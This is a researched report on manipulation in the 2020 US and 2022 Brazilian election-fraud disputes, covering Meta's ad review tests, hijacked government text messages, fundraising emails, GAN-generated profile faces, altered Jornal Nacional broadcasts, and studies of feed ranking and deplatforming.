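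In Brazil, platforms are liable for an illegal electoral advertisement only if they knew its content beforehand and disobeyed a court order to remove it. Rais and Sampaio nevertheless conclude that Meta's methods, combined with the legislation, made it liable for electoral advertising there. Because Meta reviews every advertisement before publication, it can hardly claim that it had no chance to see an illegal one.

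American law is much looser. Citizens, companies and campaign groups can all buy political advertisements, and the main prohibition applies to foreigners.

Most of the Brazilian rules concern advertising for or against candidates. They were hard to apply to a private supporter who paid in December to promote a protest outside a barracks, so Meta's own policies mattered more in the weeks after the runoff.

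### Advertisements that ran in Brazil

Bolsonaro's campaign spent 2,787,705 reais on 188 advertisements on Meta's platforms in 2022, and Lula's spent 1,312,978 reais on 424, according to the Ad Library figures that Rais and Sampaio cite. Bolsonaro's campaign paid an average of nearly 15,000 reais per advertisement and Lula's about 3,100. These sums cover ordinary campaigning and do not show how much anyone spent on claims of fraud.

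NetLab searched the library for such claims at the request of the newspaper O Globo. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil* reports that NetLab found at least 21 advertisements with electoral falsehoods that Meta had approved between 26 June and 31 July 2022. *Appeal to the Meta Oversight Board on repeated failures by Meta* (2023), by NetLab and the London-based campaign group Global Witness, gives a later and fuller count of 27 advertisements attacking the electoral system, out of 160 that dealt with the system's integrity.

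Pro-Bolsonaro politicians preparing to run for office paid for advertisements that repeated the president's language about the voting machines and the TSE. Fortune's *Facebook failed to catch blatant misinformation in ads* (2022) also reports that candidates had financed many of them. This favours the explanation that political leaders spread the claims openly, since the buyers were politicians promoting a claim Bolsonaro was already making, and the ad library showed who they were.

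O Globo published the findings, and on 16 August Meta announced that it would prohibit advertisements questioning the legitimacy of the coming election. Global Witness points out that an earlier Meta document had described a similar prohibition. To check whether the announcement had changed anything, NetLab UFRJ searched for every advertisement on electoral integrity published from 16 to 31 August on Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and the outside apps and sites where Meta sells space (*Meta Ads*, 2022).

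Fourteen of the advertisements in the second study, or 10 percent, attacked the electoral system, down from 17 percent in the first. The number per day rose, however, from 0.75 over the 36 days of the first study to almost 0.9 over the 16 days of the second. The official campaign had begun in the meantime and brought in more advertising of every kind, so it is hard to say how many such advertisements there would have been without the announcement.

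The only audience figure for advertisements of this type comes from SumOfUs' *Brazil's insurrection directly aided by tech platforms, say campaigners* (2023), which states that Facebook advertisements that cast doubt on the result, some of them calling for a military coup, received 615,000 impressions. An impression is one display of an advertisement, so the same person can account for several. SumOfUs does not say how it calculated the total or how many advertisements it includes.

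By SumOfUs's own figures, paid promotion was a small part of the traffic. Even if every impression had gone to a different voter, the advertisements would have reached about 0.4 percent of Brazil's 156 million registered voters. In the same statement, SumOfUs counted more than 22 million views of YouTube videos that promoted the stolen-election story, about 36 times the number of ad impressions.

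NetLab UFRJ searched Meta's ad library again between 24 and 26 January 2023, after the Brasília attacks. Its report, *Pro-coup ads in the Meta library* (2023), identifies 185 advertisements from November 2022 to January 2023 that openly contested Lula's victory, cast doubt on the voting machines, asked for military intervention, or invited people to the barracks or to other protests meant to change the result. This definition is wide, so the total includes both complaints about the count and calls to join a camp.

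NetLab gives no spending or audience figures for the 185 advertisements. Without them, it is hard to judge the advertisements' influence from their number, because a buyer can spend ten reais or ten thousand on one. The count may also be too low, because undeclared advertisements drop out of the library once they end. The search does establish that advertisements Meta had promised to keep out were running while the camps were full.

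### Tests of Meta's review

Campaigners have also submitted false or violent test advertisements to see whether Meta would accept them. They scheduled the advertisements and cancelled them before any appeared. These tests measure how well Meta's review works, but they are not evidence of what Brazilians saw.

| Test | Submitted | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Global Witness, August 2022 | 10 with election falsehoods | 10 |
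| Global Witness, September 2022 | The same 10, from a new account | 4 |
| Global Witness, September 2022 | 10 new ones with election falsehoods | 5 |
| Global Witness, October 2022 | The second 10 again | 5 |
| Global Witness, January 2023 | 16 with calls to violence | 14 |
| Amnesty International, August 2026 | 14 with election falsehoods, 1 neutral | 8, all with falsehoods |

The ten advertisements of August 2022 gave wrong information about when and where to vote and questioned the voting machines. Engadget's *NGO says Facebook failed to detect misinformation in Brazilian election ads* reports that Global Witness submitted them from London and Nairobi without disguising its location or including a "paid for by" label. The account had also not gone through Meta's authorisation. Meta should therefore have stopped all ten even if their content had been true.

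In the October test, Meta again accepted half of the second set, but not the same half. If an advertisement has an even chance each time, an advertiser who submits it three times has an 87.5 percent chance of getting it through at least once, provided Meta does not ban the account after a refusal. Meta did ban the test accounts, but only after Global Witness had identified them.

For the test after 8 January, Global Witness wrote 16 advertisements that called for the violent overthrow of the government and threatened Lula's voters and their children with death. It avoided coded phrases so that the violations would be easy to spot. Meta accepted 14 of the advertisements.

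Meta responded to the first test by describing its preparations, including a direct channel for the TSE to report harmful posts. It said it had removed 140,000 posts for election interference and rejected 250,000 unauthorised political advertisements in the previous election. In response to the later tests, it said the samples were very small and did not represent how it enforced its rules at scale. It also argued that its review has several layers, some of which operate only after an advertisement has gone live.

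The objection about size is partly right, because sixteen advertisements cannot show how often Meta errs across everything it reviews. But they can show that a good detection rate for such material is very unlikely. If the review had an even chance of catching each advertisement, it would let through 14 or more of the 16 only about once in 500 such tests. This calculation assumes that the decisions were independent, which they may not have been, since one organisation wrote all the texts. The objection about later checks is stronger, because the testers always withdrew their advertisements before those checks could take place. Global Witness replies that NetLab found forbidden advertisements that had already run, so the later checks had missed some as well.

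Global Witness and NetLab asked Meta's Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, to investigate in March 2023.

Amnesty International repeated the exercise before Brazil's election of October 2026. It submitted 15 advertisements to Facebook from London, through an account with no confirmed identity. One advertisement was neutral and 14 were false. Seven of the false ones made misleading claims about candidates or electoral institutions, for example that Lula would steal the election, and the other seven gave wrong information about voting. Facebook accepted eight of the false advertisements and refused the other six and the neutral one.

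Facebook explained every refusal by saying that the subject seemed to be political and the account needed to confirm its identity. It never mentioned false content. The test therefore shows that Facebook recognised 7 of 15 political advertisements as political. It does not show how Facebook would have treated the same falsehoods from a verified account, which a real party or candidate would have had. Facebook refused five of the seven advertisements that portrayed opponents as criminals or traitors, but accepted three of the four that called for the army to take power. Amnesty had written to Meta on 21 July and had received no answer when it published.

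### The Paraná text messages

In late September 2022, shortly before the first round, people in the south and southeast of Brazil received a text message supporting Bolsonaro. It included the sentence "We are going to invade Congress and the STF" (the Supreme Court). The message came from a number that the state government of Paraná used to contact residents.

The texts went out through Algar Telecom, a company from Minas Gerais, which confirmed the incident. *‘We are going to invade Congress and the STF’*, by the data protection research association Data Privacy Brasil, attributes them to an Algar employee who changed the administrator's password and then sent the message. Rafael Zanatta, the association's director, called the incident a well-executed and dangerous "social engineering attack", meaning one that exploits people's trust rather than a technical flaw. Recipients had good reason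 to trust the number because it normally sent them official notices.

Data Privacy Brasil asked public prosecutors to investigate, and planned to file complaints with the data protection authority and the telecoms regulator. Pedro Saliba, a researcher at the organisation, said the aim was to examine possible crimes against the democratic rule of law as well as misuse of personal data.

*Brazil prosecutors seek damages for over 300,000 public service users* (Candil, 2022) reports that federal prosecutors in Minas Gerais sued Algar and Celepar, Paraná's public information technology company, in October. They sought 974.4 million reais on behalf of more than 324,000 users of public services, or about 3,000 reais each, for the illegal use of their data. The number of users is the best available figure for the size of the mailing, although it counts people whose data was misused rather than confirmed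 deliveries.

If the text reached everyone it was sent to, one person with a password reached more people than a Telegram group could hold, without using forwarding, followers or fake profiles. The message named two of the three institutions whose buildings the crowd entered on 8 January. But nothing in the case connects the sender with the organisers of that attack, and Bolsonaro's supporters were already familiar with the idea of marching on the court by September.

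### Advertising, fundraising and texts in the United States

Paid advertising was less available in the US dispute because the platforms had largely stopped running political advertisements. Twitter had stopped selling them in November 2019. Facebook banned advertisements intended to delegitimise the election on 30 September 2020, and both Facebook and Google suspended political advertising when the polls closed on 3 November.

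Google lifted its pause on 10 December and imposed a new one on 14 January, after the Capitol attack. Facebook kept its pause until 4 March 2021, with an exception for Georgia before that state's Senate runoffs. Trump's campaign therefore could not openly buy advertisements on any of the three platforms claiming that he had won during the first five weeks after the vote. The 185 advertisements NetLab identified ran during the equivalent period in Brazil.

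The Trump campaign reached its existing supporters directly by email and text, without needing the platforms. The House committee examined these messages in detail. Between election day and 6 January, the campaign and the Republican Party sent supporters as many as 25 fundraising emails a day. Many asked for money to fight what they called a stolen election. The appeals raised about $250 million, nearly $100 million of it in the first week.

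Some of the Trump campaign's fundraising emails after the 2020 election asked for donations to an "Official Election Defense Fund". Campaign staff told the House January 6 committee that no such fund existed. Much of the money went to Save America, a political action committee that Trump had founded on 9 November and could use for other purposes. The donations gave the campaign a direct financial reason to keep making the fraud claims. Platforms' rules on political advertising did not apply to the emails.

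On 5 November 2020, an unsigned text message told Trump supporters in the Philadelphia area that Democrats were trying to steal the election and asked them to come to a street corner beside the convention centre, where officials were counting votes. Two people familiar with the matter told the Associated Press that the phone numbers used to send it belonged to the account of Opn Sesame, a texting company whose chief executive, Gary Coby, was also the Trump campaign's digital director. The number of recipients never became public.

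Companies like Opn Sesame sell software for what the industry calls peer-to-peer texting. It loads a list of numbers and a prepared message, and a person presses a button to send each text. The sending is coordinated and partly automated but doesn't require fake accounts or AI. In June 2020 the US telecoms regulator said that texts sent individually by hand could fall outside the limits on automatic dialling, which made it easier for campaigns to text people who had never agreed to hear from them.

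In January 2021, BuzzFeed News reported that Facebook was showing advertisements for body armour, gun holsters and other military equipment beside posts about the Capitol attack and false claims about the election. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, had seen the advertisements on an account it used to follow extremist content. The sellers may not have intended this, because Facebook's auction favours showing advertisements to users who are likely to respond, and these may well include people who read a lot about armed resistance. Facebook suspended advertisements for protective equipment and weapon accessories in the United States until at least 22 January. The reports did not show that anyone at the Capitol had bought equipment through the advertisements.

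### How much of it relied on personal data

Some senders clearly used lists of personal details to choose who received their messages. Trump's fundraisers used supporters' contact details, and the Iranian contractors who posed as the Proud Boys chose registered Democrats. The Paraná sender also used personal data, but apparently wrote to everyone on a government contact list regardless of their politics. In Philadelphia, somebody must have had a list of phone numbers, but its source is unknown.

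More precise targeting was commercially available in Brazil that year. Data Privacy Brasil (2022) complained to electoral prosecutors in São Paulo about a company, hired by the state government, that classified people by their behaviour and location and sent them automated messages on that basis. The service was meant for tasks such as telling the residents of one town about a health campaign. The same technique could just as easily have identified people who had visited a protest camp, but there is no public evidence that anyone used it this way before 8 January.

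NetLab recorded the dates of the 185 Brazilian advertisements and the pages responsible for them, but did not state in its published summary whether the buyers targeted people on uploaded lists, people with particular interests or all adults in Brazil. Meta's auction would have used personal data in any of these cases. The company's records could show which users it selected and how many of them already followed pages that supported a coup.

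## How much of the content was made by AI

AI produced very little of the content that investigators have traced in the two disputes. Most of the known examples are portraits for fake accounts, and the rest are a cloned voice and some videos with synthetic faces. Nearly all circulated before the votes, and none of the videos accused anyone of stealing an election.

| Material | When it circulated | What AI made | Known use in fraud claims after the vote |
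|---|---|---|---|
| The BL, a pro-Trump network on Facebook | 2019 | Portraits | None |
| Rally Forge's invented conservatives | Until October 2020 | Some portraits | None |
| PeaceData and NAEBC, two Russian-run news sites | Until autumn 2020 | Portraits | None for PeaceData; unclear for NAEBC |
| Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese video network | Summer 2020 | Portraits, perhaps voice-overs | None |
| Clip of a newsreader insulting Lula | July and August 2022 | Voice | None |
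| Pornographic video of the singer Anitta | July 2022 | Face | None |
| Bruno Sartori's political satires | 2022 | Faces and voices | None |
| News broadcast with reversed poll figures | August and September 2022 | Probably nothing | Indirect at most |

### How a GAN makes a face

Of the two competing networks in a GAN, the generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The discriminator receives a mixture of generated pictures and real photographs, and gives each one a probability, *D*, of being real. Training adjusts both networks a little at a time, over and over, and pulls a single quantity in opposite directions:

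*V* = average of log *D*(real photograph) + average of log(1 − *D*(generated picture)).

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise *V* and the generator to lower it. Early on, the discriminator might give real photographs a probability of 0.9 and generated ones 0.1, which makes *V* about −0.21 in natural logarithms. If it can no longer tell them apart and gives everything 0.5, *V* falls to −1.39. After that, the user needs only the generator, which makes a new face from each new list of numbers.

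The generator reproduces visual patterns from its training photographs, but it isn't taught anatomy or how people dress. It works best around the eyes, nose and mouth, where the photographs are most alike. Elsewhere, earrings may not match, glasses frames may merge into the cheek, and the background is often an unidentifiable blur. Errors also appear in hats and collars.

The position of the eyes is a more useful clue. StyleGAN2, the model behind the best-known website for such portraits, was trained on photographs with the face in the same place, so the eyes in its portraits are in the same place too. Investigators overlay several suspicious profile pictures and make them semi-transparent. If the eyes line up while the hair and shoulders blur, the pictures probably came from a GAN. The test works much better on a group than on one picture, because an ordinary portrait can have its eyes in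 that position by chance, and cropping a generated portrait moves its eyes.

### How common these faces were on Twitter

Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024), in *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, turned the eye test into a number. Their software finds the eyes in a profile picture and gives their positions as fractions of its width and height. The score is

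(distance of the left eye from its usual GAN position + the same distance for the right eye) ÷ 2√2,

where the division keeps the result between 0 and 1. Any picture that scored below 0.02 counted as a candidate. In a picture 400 pixels wide, that allows the eyes to be off by about 11 pixels on average.

This threshold caught 99.4 percent of the GAN portraits that the researchers had already collected from Twitter. It flagged 1,181 accounts in a random sample of 254,275 active ones. Yang, Singh and Menczer report that two of them inspected every flagged picture, and both considered 113, fewer than one in ten, at least likely to be GAN faces and 54 highly likely.

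The two counts give a range of 0.021 to 0.044 percent of accounts, or between one in 4,700 and one in 2,250. The researchers consider this a lower bound because the test can miss tilted or stretched portraits. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (Ricker et al., 2024) used a trained classifier on about 15 million profile pictures and found a similar figure, 0.052 percent.

Both samples date from 2023, after the two disputes had ended, and more than half of the accounts that Ricker and colleagues identified were created that year. If the same shares had applied to the 2.6 million users in Abilov and colleagues' data on the 2020 fraud claims, between about 550 and 1,350 would have had GAN faces. That would be enough for a small campaign, but far too few to account for a conversation of that size. The true share in 2020 is unknown and could have been higher among people arguing about politics.

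The accounts that Yang, Singh and Menczer collected mostly did other things. One group replied to strangers with fake screenshots of Elon Musk's posts to direct them to scam websites. The largest group, with 1,066 accounts, retweeted Musk, Donald Trump Jr., Fox News, President Biden's official account and an anime distributor, for no obvious reason.

These estimates also miss pictures from the newer image generators that opened to the public in 2022, because those pictures lack the fixed eye position. Neither count would include fake Bolsonaro supporters created with one of those tools.

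### Generated faces before the American vote

Facebook removed The BL in December 2019. It was the first large network in which researchers had found GAN faces, according to WIRED's *Facebook Removes Accounts With AI-Generated Profile Photos* (2019). The BL presented itself as an American news outlet, and Facebook linked it to the pro-Trump newspaper The Epoch Times. People in Vietnam and the United States ran its pages. The network had 610 Facebook accounts, 156 groups, 89 pages and 72 Instagram accounts, with an audience of about 55 million.

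Graphika and the Digital Forensic Research Lab identified 18 probable GAN portraits in the network. The fake accounts ran groups with names like "America Needs President Trump" and liked and reposted The BL's articles. The portraits made group administrators look like ordinary supporters, but stolen photographs would have worked almost as well because the network's reach came from its groups and pages. Facebook took the network down more than ten months before the election, so these accounts had no part in the dispute.

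The two Russian-run sites were much smaller. PeaceData targeted the American left and attacked Biden for being too conservative. NAEBC, short for Newsroom for American and European Based Citizens, targeted the far right and supported Trump. Facebook attributed PeaceData to people linked to the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll farm, and Reuters reported that the same people ran NAEBC. Graphika's *Step into My Parler* found that the two sites strongly resembled each other, but that there wasn't enough public evidence to settle who was behind them. Both claimed to be young European news outlets, and both had fictional editors with GAN-generated faces.

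Three of NAEBC's five invented staff had such portraits. By the end of September 2020, its accounts had about 14,000 followers on Parler and 3,000 on Gab, another small platform popular with the right. They were following 22,000 accounts on Parler and 11,000 on Gab, so many of their followers may just have been following back. PeaceData's main English Facebook page had about 200 followers.

Little of NAEBC's output concerned the election. On 26 September the persona Leo posted that someone had dumped postal ballots, and urged everybody to vote in person. The picture in the post came from The Gateway Pundit, the site that had spread the story of the Wisconsin ditch. This post is the closest that either site is known to have come to the fraud claims, and it involved no AI-generated face, since Leo's profile picture was a hammer of Thor.

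PeaceData closed its site in September, after Facebook and Twitter exposed it. NAEBC's accounts were still posting on Parler and Gab on 1 October, when Graphika published its findings. There is no evidence that the accounts joined the dispute after the vote, though they may have.

Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network, began posting English-language videos in June 2020. In *Spamouflage Goes to America* (2020), Nimmo, François and colleagues found AI-generated (GAN) portraits on YouTube accounts that commented on the videos and on Twitter accounts that reposted them. The researchers could not link the network to the Chinese government.

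Software read many of the scripts aloud, and in some videos it pronounced "the U.S. government" as "the us government". The voice may have come from a machine-learning model or an older kind of speech program, so it is unclear whether the voice-overs count as AI-generated. The operators could finish a video within 36 hours of an American announcement, which may explain why they wanted automatic narration.

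Hardly anyone watched the network's videos. One had three views and 56 likes, so most of the likes evidently came from accounts that had not watched it. In early August the network used more than two dozen channels to promote a video arguing that Americans were turning against Trump and that he would probably lose the election. Stop the Steal later claimed nearly the opposite. Nimmo and colleagues' study ends that month, so it does not cover the period after the vote.

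### The altered *Jornal Nacional* broadcasts

In 2022 people circulated at least two kinds of altered video from *Jornal Nacional*, TV Globo's evening news and the biggest news programme in Brazil. The press called both kinds deepfakes. The most detailed account is Victor Góis Pacheco's master's thesis, *As verdades dos profundamente falsos* (2023). This is a different Pacheco from the one who measured bot scores.

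The first was a 14-second clip that had 2.3 million views by 1 August. After the programme's opening titles, the presenter William Bonner seems to announce "the meeting of two bandits". The picture cuts to Lula embracing his running mate, Geraldo Alckmin, and Bonner's voice apologises for showing the wrong thieves. The clip spread on TikTok, Kwai, Twitter and Facebook.

The video's maker had taken footage from the 12 July edition and added a synthetic voice. To produce such a voice, software learns from recordings of a person and then reads typed text aloud. The voice matched Bonner's tone, but it spoke too fast and without pausing for breath, and his lips and hands moved out of time with the words. Comprova, a fact-checking project run jointly by Brazilian newsrooms, concluded that someone had used a deepfake tool to make the audio.

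The second kind reversed the results of an opinion poll. On 15 August the presenter Renata Vasconcellos announced Ipec's first poll for Globo on the presidential race, which had Lula at 44 percent and Bolsonaro at 32. The altered version swapped the two figures, both in her words and in the bar chart.

Cruz (2026), in *A primeira deepfake eleitoral no Brasil*, describes the video shot by shot. The video opens with a wide view of the studio, moves in on Vasconcellos and then jumps to the chart, which copies the programme's blue background and lettering. The false voice track includes the margin-of-error ranges, 42 to 46 percent for Bolsonaro and 30 to 34 for Lula. The figures for all the candidates, blank votes and undecided voters still add up to 100 percent, as they would if someone had just swapped the two leaders' figures. The jump to the chart is one of the few visible faults, because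 the programme normally cuts more smoothly.

A forger could do this without generating any speech. Vasconcellos had read out both names and both percentages, so the forger only had to move the recording of one name in front of the other candidate's percentage. Her lip movements did not have to match the audio while the chart covered the picture. Changing the chart meant swapping two bars and their labels, which ordinary editing software can do.

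One copy had a strip in the national colours with Bolsonaro's slogan, "God, fatherland and family". No newsroom would broadcast that, so whoever added it probably wanted to please supporters more than to fool neutral viewers.

The video spread on WhatsApp, where nobody could count the viewers. One copy on YouTube got more than 1,400 views in 12 hours. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Deepfake*, Comprova counted 2.5 million views on TikTok for an August video with reversed results. The magazine also describes a September version in which Bonner and Vasconcellos both appeared to announce the false figures.

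Fact-checkers worked quickly, since they could compare the video with the real programme. Aos Fatos published a fact-check on 17 August, two days after the broadcast, according to CIMPLE Explorer (2022), a database of published fact-checks. On 19 September *Jornal Nacional* told viewers about the altered videos and explained deepfakes, and Vasconcellos said the real poll had shown the opposite. Góis Pacheco found that the programme's tweet of this segment made up 188 of 400 sampled tweets about deepfakes over the next few days.

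The video kept circulating after the checks and the correction on air. Bolsonaro's supporters were still sharing it on Facebook in mid-September, a month after the first check. The CIMPLE Explorer database also lists checks of similar claims by the Portuguese news site Observador on 28 September and by Aos Fatos on 11 October. Public platforms could remove the copies posted on them, but they could not search encrypted WhatsApp chats for the rest.

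### Whether "deepfake" is the right word

The Bonner clip can be called a deepfake because software imitated Bonner's voice to make him appear to say something he had not said. Only the sound was made by AI, and the pictures were ordinary footage.

The term "deepfake" probably does not fit the poll video. Bruno Sartori, who makes deepfakes professionally, told Pesquisa FAPESP that the video's creators had cut the audio and reversed its order by traditional means, and called the result a shallowfake. Anderson Rocha, a computer scientist at the University of Campinas who develops detection software, said that deepfake technology could have played a part but that confirming this would require a closer analysis. Góis Pacheco prefers "cheapfake", a term for manipulation with simple tools.

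Cruz disagrees and calls the video Brazil's first widely documented electoral deepfake, with a synthesised voice and matching lip movements. But he based this on how the video looked and sounded and did not report a forensic test. Souza's *Fake news política no Brasil* has "deepfake" in its full title, but its abstract describes the case as a video falsification. Fact-checkers at the news site UOL used the older word *montagem* in the web address of their article. CIMPLE Explorer dates that article to 19 August, a day after a UOL columnist had announced the first deepfake of the campaign.

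Sartori's explanation is the most convincing because it is the simplest one that accounts for everything in the video. Rocha's program looks for altered faces, and in tests it correctly classified 88 percent of low-resolution videos and 95 percent of sharper ones. But if the forger only rearranged genuine footage and sound, the program had no altered face to find.

### Satire and a pornographic fake

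Much of the AI-made political video in Brazil that year was satire, and its best-known creator was Sartori. Early in 2022 he published a video in which Lula complains that a supermarket jar of peanut sweets is full around the edge and empty in the middle. Correio Braziliense (2022) reports that he made it as a warning and thought many people could take it for real. In late August he released a fictional *Jornal Nacional* interview in which Bonner and Bolsonaro trade insults, with a caption stating that the image and audio were digital creations.

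The video of Anitta was an attack on a prominent supporter of Lula. In July, after she had declared her support for him, pro-Bolsonaro groups on WhatsApp and TikTok circulated a pornographic scene with her face on another woman's body and a caption saying she was better when silent. Sartori exposed the fake by posting the same scene with other women's faces. The video had nothing to do with how Brazil counted its votes.

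Góis Pacheco's data show how much of the discussion these few cases took up. Between 20 July and 31 October 2022, he collected more than 6,000 Portuguese tweets containing the word "deepfake". Twitter's software linked 389 of them to *Jornal Nacional* and the election, and 293 to Anitta. Sartori's account received 778 mentions. These figures measure discussion of deepfakes, often by people exposing them, not the number of deepfakes. The collection also stops the day after the runoff, just as the roadblocks were spreading.

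### Old footage and false captions

Most of the visual evidence for the fraud claims did not require AI. A poster could misdescribe a genuine picture, as happened in the United States with the picture of the photographer moving his equipment. Changing a caption takes no effort and leaves no signs of editing in the picture.

The researchers Britt Paris and Joan Donovan treat such relabelling as the simplest form of audiovisual manipulation. Cutting a clip or changing its speed takes slightly more work. Face swaps and cloned voices are among the most expensive forms, although they became cheaper every year.

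Brazilian campaigners had plenty of practice with the cheap methods. Among the 15 most shared false stories that Aos Fatos identified in the 2018 election were three videos, and all three used real footage:

- A crowd watching Brazil play Serbia at the World Cup became a rally for Bolsonaro's recovery after he was stabbed. It had nearly 230,000 shares on Facebook.
- Protesters surrounding a car in 2017 became supporters of Lula's party attacking a mother and child.
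- Fernando Haddad, the party's candidate, seemed to concede defeat. He was really talking about the São Paulo mayoral election two years earlier.

The closest thing to a broad sample for 2022 is a set of 219 checks that Aos Fatos and another fact-checking organisation, Agência Lupa, published between 29 August and 31 October. False material about voting and electoral fraud was the most common, and much of it was audiovisual. But a video hoax can be an old clip with a new caption, so the format alone does not show how many items were made with AI.

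Counting every AI-made item in published fact-checks would not show what share of everything people saw was made by AI. Fact-checkers choose claims that are already popular or seem dangerous, and a deepfake is more newsworthy than another mislabelled photograph, so they are likely to cover AI-made falsehoods more thoroughly than others. If AI-made items are scarce even in fact-checks, they were probably scarcer in ordinary chat groups.

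The American case is clearer. Góis Pacheco observes that elaborate synthetic videos did not circulate in the 2020 US election, despite years of predictions that they would. The most damaging videos were simple. The Facebook video about felt-tip pens in Arizona, which has had more views than the known totals for either *Jornal Nacional* video, showed a real woman making a mistaken claim. The Iranian contractors staged their hacking video.

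The people disputing the results had little need for AI, because their supporters were already supplying evidence and a real voter with a real complaint was more persuasive than an invented one. Deepfakes would mainly have helped in faking a confession, for example by an election official, but no such recording is known from either dispute.

### Machine-written text

No one has documented AI-written text promoting the fraud claims in either dispute. The copied tweets in the American data are sometimes called automated, but this means that software posted them, not that it wrote them.

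The identical wording of the copypasta is a reason to doubt that a language model was involved. An operator with a good text generator could have produced a thousand versions of the message in different styles, and researchers looking for near-copies would have missed most of them. The people behind the copypasta either had no such tool or saw no need to hide the repetition.

The Russian operators relied on human writers. Graphika attributes NAEBC's first articles to the operators themselves, who left out "a" and "the" or put them in the wrong places, as Russian speakers often do. From August 2020 the operators mostly copied articles from other sites or commissioned them from Americans who did not know whom they were working for. In emails seen by Reuters, they gave one writer a topic and four lines of argument, three of which appeared in the finished article.

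The lack of evidence of AI-generated content is more reassuring for the United States than for Brazil, because by 2022 good text generators were much easier to get. A few sentences of machine-written Portuguese in a WhatsApp group would have looked like a person's writing.

Investigators usually catch AI-generated text only when the operator is careless. Yang, Singh and Menczer found one group of Twitter accounts because they had posted phrases like "as an AI language model", the standard opening of ChatGPT's refusals. Earlier models did not typically produce these phrases, so the same search would not find AI-generated text from the 2022 campaign.

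### Brazil's rules on AI since 2024

The TSE had no rules specific to AI in 2022, so it handled altered videos under its general powers over false content. It adopted AI rules on 27 February 2024, before that year's municipal elections. Campaigns that use AI to create or alter material must now say so prominently and name the technology. They may not use a chatbot or avatar to simulate a conversation with a candidate or another real person.

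The TSE also banned deepfakes from electoral campaigning. The ban covers synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictional person to help or harm a candidate, even if that person has agreed to it. A candidate who breaks the rule can lose the right to run or, if elected, be removed from office.

A separate clause prohibits fabricated or manipulated campaign content that spreads plainly false claims or misleadingly presented facts and could damage the election. Under these rules, a campaign that published the Bonner clip would violate the ban on deepfakes. A campaign that published the poll video would violate the wider clause, whether the video was made with AI or ordinary editing software. The argument over the word "deepfake" would therefore matter less to a judge than to a researcher counting AI-made items.

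Brazil's first presidential election since the TSE adopted these rules was in October 2026. By then anyone could generate a realistic video with lip-synced speech from a short written description. A forger in 2022 had to find suitable footage of Bonner, clone his voice and accept that his lips would not match the words. The number of AI-made falsehoods in the 2026 campaign therefore doesn't show how many there were in 2022. To measure the change, researchers would have to compare fact-checks by the same organisations from both years, using the same definition of "AI-made" for each item. A definition as loose as the one many newspapers used in 2022 would count the poll video as AI-made and make the growth since then look smaller than it was.

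## Whether the manipulation changed beliefs or brought people to the riots

The number of bots, fake accounts and AI-made videos in a dispute does not show how they affected people. Manipulation can bring a false claim to more people, convince people who would otherwise have doubted it, or lead someone to travel to the capital. Commentary on the two riots often fails to separate these effects. A Trump voter in Ohio might have seen the felt-tip pen story forty times because a script kept posting it, and still thought it silly. Another might have believed in widespread fraud since 2016 and stayed at home on 6 January, as nearly all believers did.

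### How many people saw the claims

The best test of whether something increases exposure is to change it for a random group of users and compare what they see with what others see. Researchers did this with Facebook's feed, but nobody did it with fake accounts in either dispute, so there is no direct test of how far those accounts widened the audience.

Facebook ran these experiments with outside academics around the 2020 election. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that the company could not suppress the results. Michael Wagner, the professor who monitored the project, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

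Three of the experiments altered the feed from late September to late December 2020, which includes the first seven weeks of the dispute. In one, users saw the newest posts first instead of those the algorithm picked, and the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. In another, Facebook hid reshared posts, and users saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy outlets.

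*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes the third experiment, in which Facebook lowered the ranking of posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's politics. Posts from these sources fell from 53.7 to 36.2 percent of what people saw, and posts from repeat spreaders of misinformation fell from 0.76 to 0.55 percent. The average user in the comparison group saw 267 posts a day, about two of them from repeat spreaders.

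People saw more dubious material with the chronological feed than with Facebook's algorithm, so the algorithm does not seem to have promoted it. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argue that the experiment did not test the usual algorithm. Facebook introduced its 63 break-glass measures during the experiment, and Guess and colleagues, who ran it, did not report them. In separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 percent after election day.

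Guess and colleagues found that the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9 percent lower with the algorithm than in the chronological feed. If the emergency measures cut that share by 24 percent throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would still have kept it roughly 22 percent below the chronological feed's (0.591 ÷ 0.76 = 0.78). The measures would then account for nearly half of the difference. Their contribution could be smaller, because 40 of the experiment's 90 days came before the drop, or larger if a surge of fraud claims partly hid their effect. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently, so this calculation is only approximate.

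Twitter banned Trump on 8 January 2021 and removed about 70,000 other accounts that month. The removals changed the platform abruptly, though they were not an experiment. Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection*, report on a study in the journal *Nature* that followed more than 500,000 users from June 2020 to February 2021. Links to misinformation sites had stayed common between the election and the attack, but their share of tweets dropped sharply after the removals. Followers of the banned accounts also shared fewer such links, and some other people who regularly spread false claims, including QAnon followers, left Twitter by choice.

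The researchers could not reliably measure the size of the effect, because the attack and the news coverage of it came in the same few days. Manoel Ribeiro, who studies content moderation at the Swiss university EPFL, praised their methods but warned that sharing might have risen elsewhere, such as on Telegram or Gab.

Later studies disagree about how long the effects lasted. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* examines vaccine content from a community of American right-wing leaders that had included Trump. After the removals, the odds of such content fell to about a seventh of what earlier data predicted (odds ratio 0.14, 95 percent confidence interval 0.11 to 0.17), but part of the decrease later reversed. Fraud claims may have changed differently.

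In *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (2025), Buntain and Snegovaya tracked 793 Twitter users who had answered a survey around the election. They judged each user's political leaning from the news sites they linked to. Right after the account removals that followed January 6, these users linked to more extreme sites, a shift about as large as moving from The Washington Post to HuffPost. Within a few weeks they returned to their earlier level, and they then kept moving towards the centre. Similar users on Reddit became less extreme at once and showed no later trend.

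Buntain and Snegovaya warn against reading this as proof of causation. They also had to leave out people who had stopped posting by April 2022, who were more often conservative and may have reacted most strongly to the bans.

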